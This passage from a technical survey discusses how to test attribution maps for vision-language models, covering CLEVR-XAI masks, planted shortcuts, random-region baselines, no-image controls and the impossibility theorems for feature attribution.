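The pointing game assumes that the model used the object that people annotated. A program that located dogs without using the VLM would get a perfect score on photographs of dogs, and a correct map can lose points if the model relies on context, as the first section noted.

Arras and colleagues point to classifiers that missed a cow because it was on a beach, and to one that reported a "herd of sheep" in a green, hilly landscape with no sheep. They also object to measures that compare the whole highlighted area with the whole object. A model may need only a dog's head, in which case a correct map covers only part of the dog.

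The assumption that a VLM used the annotated evidence is safer for questions whose answer appears in one small place. A VLM that correctly reads an unusual number from a document has probably used the patches that contain it. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) uses four sets of questions about text in documents and photographs, with a box around the evidence for each answer. It labels every patch as evidence or not and calculates the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evidence patch has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen other patch. If the answer appears twice and the annotators marked only one copy, a correct attribution map could still get a lower AUROC.

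### Synthetic scenes with a known answer

The CLEVR-XAI benchmark (Arras et al.) removes many of these doubts by using computer-generated scenes. It contains 10,000 images, each with 3 to 10 simple solids on a plain grey surface. The background gives no information about the answer, and the program that draws each scene records which pixels belong to each object.

For 39,761 simple questions, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the correct region is the one object the question asks about. Another 100,000 questions involve several objects. Arras and colleagues saw no single right way to decide which of them belong in the correct region, so they defined four masks of increasing size. They based the masks on the steps in the program that generates each question, where each step may select a set of objects.

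In their example, the question identifies a shiny sphere and then refers to the other objects of the same size. The scores in the table are averages over the complex questions. They measure mass accuracy, the share of a map's total attribution that falls inside the mask:

| Mask | Objects in the example | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects that the question must identify uniquely | The sphere | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
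| The same, plus the last non-empty set that the steps select | The sphere and three other small objects | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Every object selected at any step | The same, plus a large shiny cylinder | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| All objects | All objects | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.34 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. The choice of mask changes the methods' scores a great deal but leaves their ranking largely the same.

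For simple questions about one object, LRP scored 0.85, Integrated Gradients 0.71 and Grad-CAM 0.09. These scores are somewhat inflated because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings using the same questions.

These results conflict with those of an older kind of test, which randomises a network's weights and checks whether its maps change. Grad-CAM passed that test, while Guided Backpropagation, another gradient-based method, failed it. Yet on the simple questions in CLEVR-XAI, Guided Backpropagation put 58% of its attribution on the target and 72% on objects of any kind. About four-fifths of its attribution to objects went to the right one, so it did more than trace outlines.

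CLEVR-XAI has limits as a test of ablation-based attribution. None of the ten methods it compares builds its map by removing regions, and the model is a small network trained on CLEVR-style scenes, not a general-purpose VLM. The ground-truth masks also leave out shadows, which a model could use to recognise shapes.

The masks also don't show which of several similar objects a model used. For "Is there a cube?" in a scene with three cubes, the second mask in the table contains all three. A map that puts all the attribution on one cube gets a perfect score, and so does a map that divides it equally among the three, regardless of which cube the model relied on.

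#### Planted shortcuts

An experimenter can get closer to knowing the correct attribution by training a model to rely on something irrelevant. For example, the object detector described in the section on random masking was trained on images with small squares beside the targets. Before anyone looked at an attribution map, a sharp drop in accuracy on images without the squares had shown that the detector relied on them. This test is essential because a model may not learn to use a clue planted in its training data.

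Testing attributions on duplicate evidence would need a different design. The training images could contain a marker on the left, on the right, or on both sides, with the same label in all three cases. If the model then gives that label when either marker is visible but not when both are missing, a correct analysis of an image with both should find a strong negative interaction between the markers. This would still not show which marker the model uses when both are present.

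For generative VLMs, *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* uses scenes generated by a program with fixed random seeds, so the researchers know every object's attributes and can reproduce each scene exactly. Knowing what an image contains doesn't establish which parts of it the model uses.

Another test takes much less compute and checks the attribution software. The experimenter replaces the VLM with a few lines of code that return 1 if at least one of the two dogs is visible and 0 otherwise. Software for Shapley values should then give each dog 1/2, and software for interactions should give the pair −1. If the software returns other values, its results for a real model are unreliable too.

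### Random regions, different fills and repeated runs

Any removal experiment can include random regions as a baseline. *EvalAttAI* (2023) also runs its deletion and insertion tests on a map of random noise, and measures how much better each attribution map does. For a single object, the random regions should match its size and shape. If a dog covers 12 neighbouring patches, the comparison should use connected blocks of 12 patches elsewhere in the picture, because 12 scattered patches would hide small parts of many things.

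Nineteen such blocks are enough for a simple test. If the dog's region were no different from the others, removing it would cause the largest of the 20 drops about one time in 20. The blocks must avoid the second dog, or removing some of them will also remove evidence.

The replacement content needs the same care. A poor choice can cause the missingness bias described earlier, and it can also make an otherwise good method much less accurate. When Arras and colleagues used a black baseline for Integrated Gradients instead of a grey one close to the background colour, its mass accuracy on simple questions fell from 0.71 to 0.27.

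Random masks, noise fills and sampled answers all change with the random seed, so the experimenter should repeat the whole procedure with several seeds and report the spread, to show how much of the result is chance. Results also vary between images. On the DeiT3 model, Izadi and colleagues' method had a deletion area of 31.6 and Grad-CAM had 31.8, each plus or minus about 0.9, so the method's first place is only weak evidence that it is better.

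### The same question without the image

Asking the question with a blank image or no image shows which answers the model can produce from the wording alone. According to *MIRAGE* (2026), leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their original accuracy on six widely used benchmarks when they received no images. They answered as if they could see a picture, and sometimes described it. Guessing among the listed options explains part of that accuracy, but not all of it.

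The result depends heavily on the questions. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) replaced the pictures with noise, and accuracy still averaged 95% on ordinary questions but was much lower on questions about scenes that contradict common sense.

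Results can differ even between tasks in one benchmark. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested three models with and without images, averaging five runs. Without images, accuracy barely changed on three tasks and fell by up to 60 percentage points on others. Gemma4-31B still scored 100% on one multiple-choice task with a fixed layout. Many of the scores that barely changed came from models that gave the same answer every time, which happened to match the most frequent label.

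The comparison should therefore cover individual answers as well as overall accuracy. A model might get 60% right in both conditions but on different questions, in which case the image matters a great deal.

#### When the image and the wording agree

A model may have used the image even if its answer stays the same when the image is removed. The question's wording and the image can each be enough to produce the answer, so removing only one has no effect, just as removing one of two dogs from a picture can leave the answer "dog" unchanged. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each answer with the one the model gives without the image, and treats a match only as an indirect sign that the model wasn't using the image.

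*Seeing without Looking* (2026) lists other reasons why an answer can survive heavy damage to the image: the remaining parts may repeat the same information, or the question may need only coarse visual detail. If the answer survives the loss of most patches but changes in the no-image run, the question's wording wasn't enough by itself to produce it.

A picture that contradicts expectations provides a stronger test. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, built 4,500 multiple-choice questions about rare but possible scenes, such as a square watermelon. They first asked each model without the image and recorded its answer. They then excluded the questions it had already got right and measured how often it repeated its wrong answer after seeing the picture:

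| Model | Repeated its no-image answer | Correct with the image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 72% | 21% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 60% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 59% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 43% | 51% |
| InternVL3.5 2B | 52% | 43% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 30% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | 70% |

In all six open families that Ma and colleagues tested, the largest model was on average less likely than the smallest to repeat the answer it gave without the image. This contradicts their conclusion that reliance on expectations doesn't decrease as models get larger. The conclusion fits some categories of question better, and in many cases the image still hardly changed the larger models' confidence.

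Asking Qwen3-VL 8B to reason step by step raised its rate from 43% to 48%. An experimenter who lets a model reason before answering should therefore also let it reason in the no-image run.

Ma and colleagues measure the change in confidence as the log-odds of the correct answer with the image minus its log-odds without the image. If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.95, the gain is 2.94 − (−2.94), or about 5.9. Like the full-blur comparison in the first section, this gain shows whether there is much for a map to explain. Even when it is close to zero, individual patches can have effects that cancel out, so the random-region control is still worth running.

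### Impossibility theorems

Some limits remain however well researchers test their maps. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear (vary together). For a collinear pair, choosing which to rank first amounts to a coin flip. The dataset in which every image contains two copies of the same picture is an extreme case. Their solution is to average Shapley-based attributions over an ensemble of models, but that average doesn't show which copy a particular model uses.

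Bilodeau and colleagues proved a different limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their theorem concerns attempts to infer from an attribution how a model behaves near the actual input, for example whether the score changes when dog A fades slightly. It applies to methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the model's output for the image minus its average output over a baseline distribution, which supplies the replacement content.
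- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

The theorem also makes two assumptions. The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain models that behave in a given way near the input and differently further away, a condition that neural networks easily meet. And the baseline distribution must include values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. Then, for any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of nearby behaviour:

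Specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the lowest probability of correctly reporting a change, across all models in which the change occurs. Specificity is the lowest probability of correctly reporting no change, across all models in which it doesn't occur. Someone who ignores the attribution and reports a change at random 80% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.2, which already reaches the limit.

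Two models can give a region the same attribution but respond differently when it is partly faded. Let a be the visibility of dog A, from 0 when the fill covers it completely to 1 in the original photograph. The first model's score is a. The second model's score rises from 0 to 1 as a goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. Both models score 1 with the dog and 0 without it, so the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients each give the dog an attribution of 1 in both models. But fading the dog to a = 0.8 lowers the first model's score by 0.2 and leaves the second model's score unchanged.

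The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and the common version of SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. This version of SHAP fills in hidden features without regard to the visible ones. The theorem extends to groups of features, so it still applies when a whole dog is treated as one region. Related results cover searching for spurious features and for changes that would reverse a decision. In experiments on image data, the methods did little better than guessing.

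Banzhaf values don't generally add up to the total, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them. The two-model example still applies, because with only one feature the Banzhaf value is also 1 in both cases.

This result is about the worst case, so it doesn't prove that a Shapley map misleads for every VLM. Someone who knew more about how a particular model behaves could perhaps learn more from its map, but the map alone doesn't provide that knowledge.

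The experimenter can avoid this problem by measuring the change of interest directly. To find out what happens when dog A fades, they fade it and run the model again. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on the relevant inputs. The leave-one-out drop directly measures only the effect of covering dog A completely with a particular fill. In the example, the drop is 1 for both models, so it can't show which model's output would change if dog A faded slightly.
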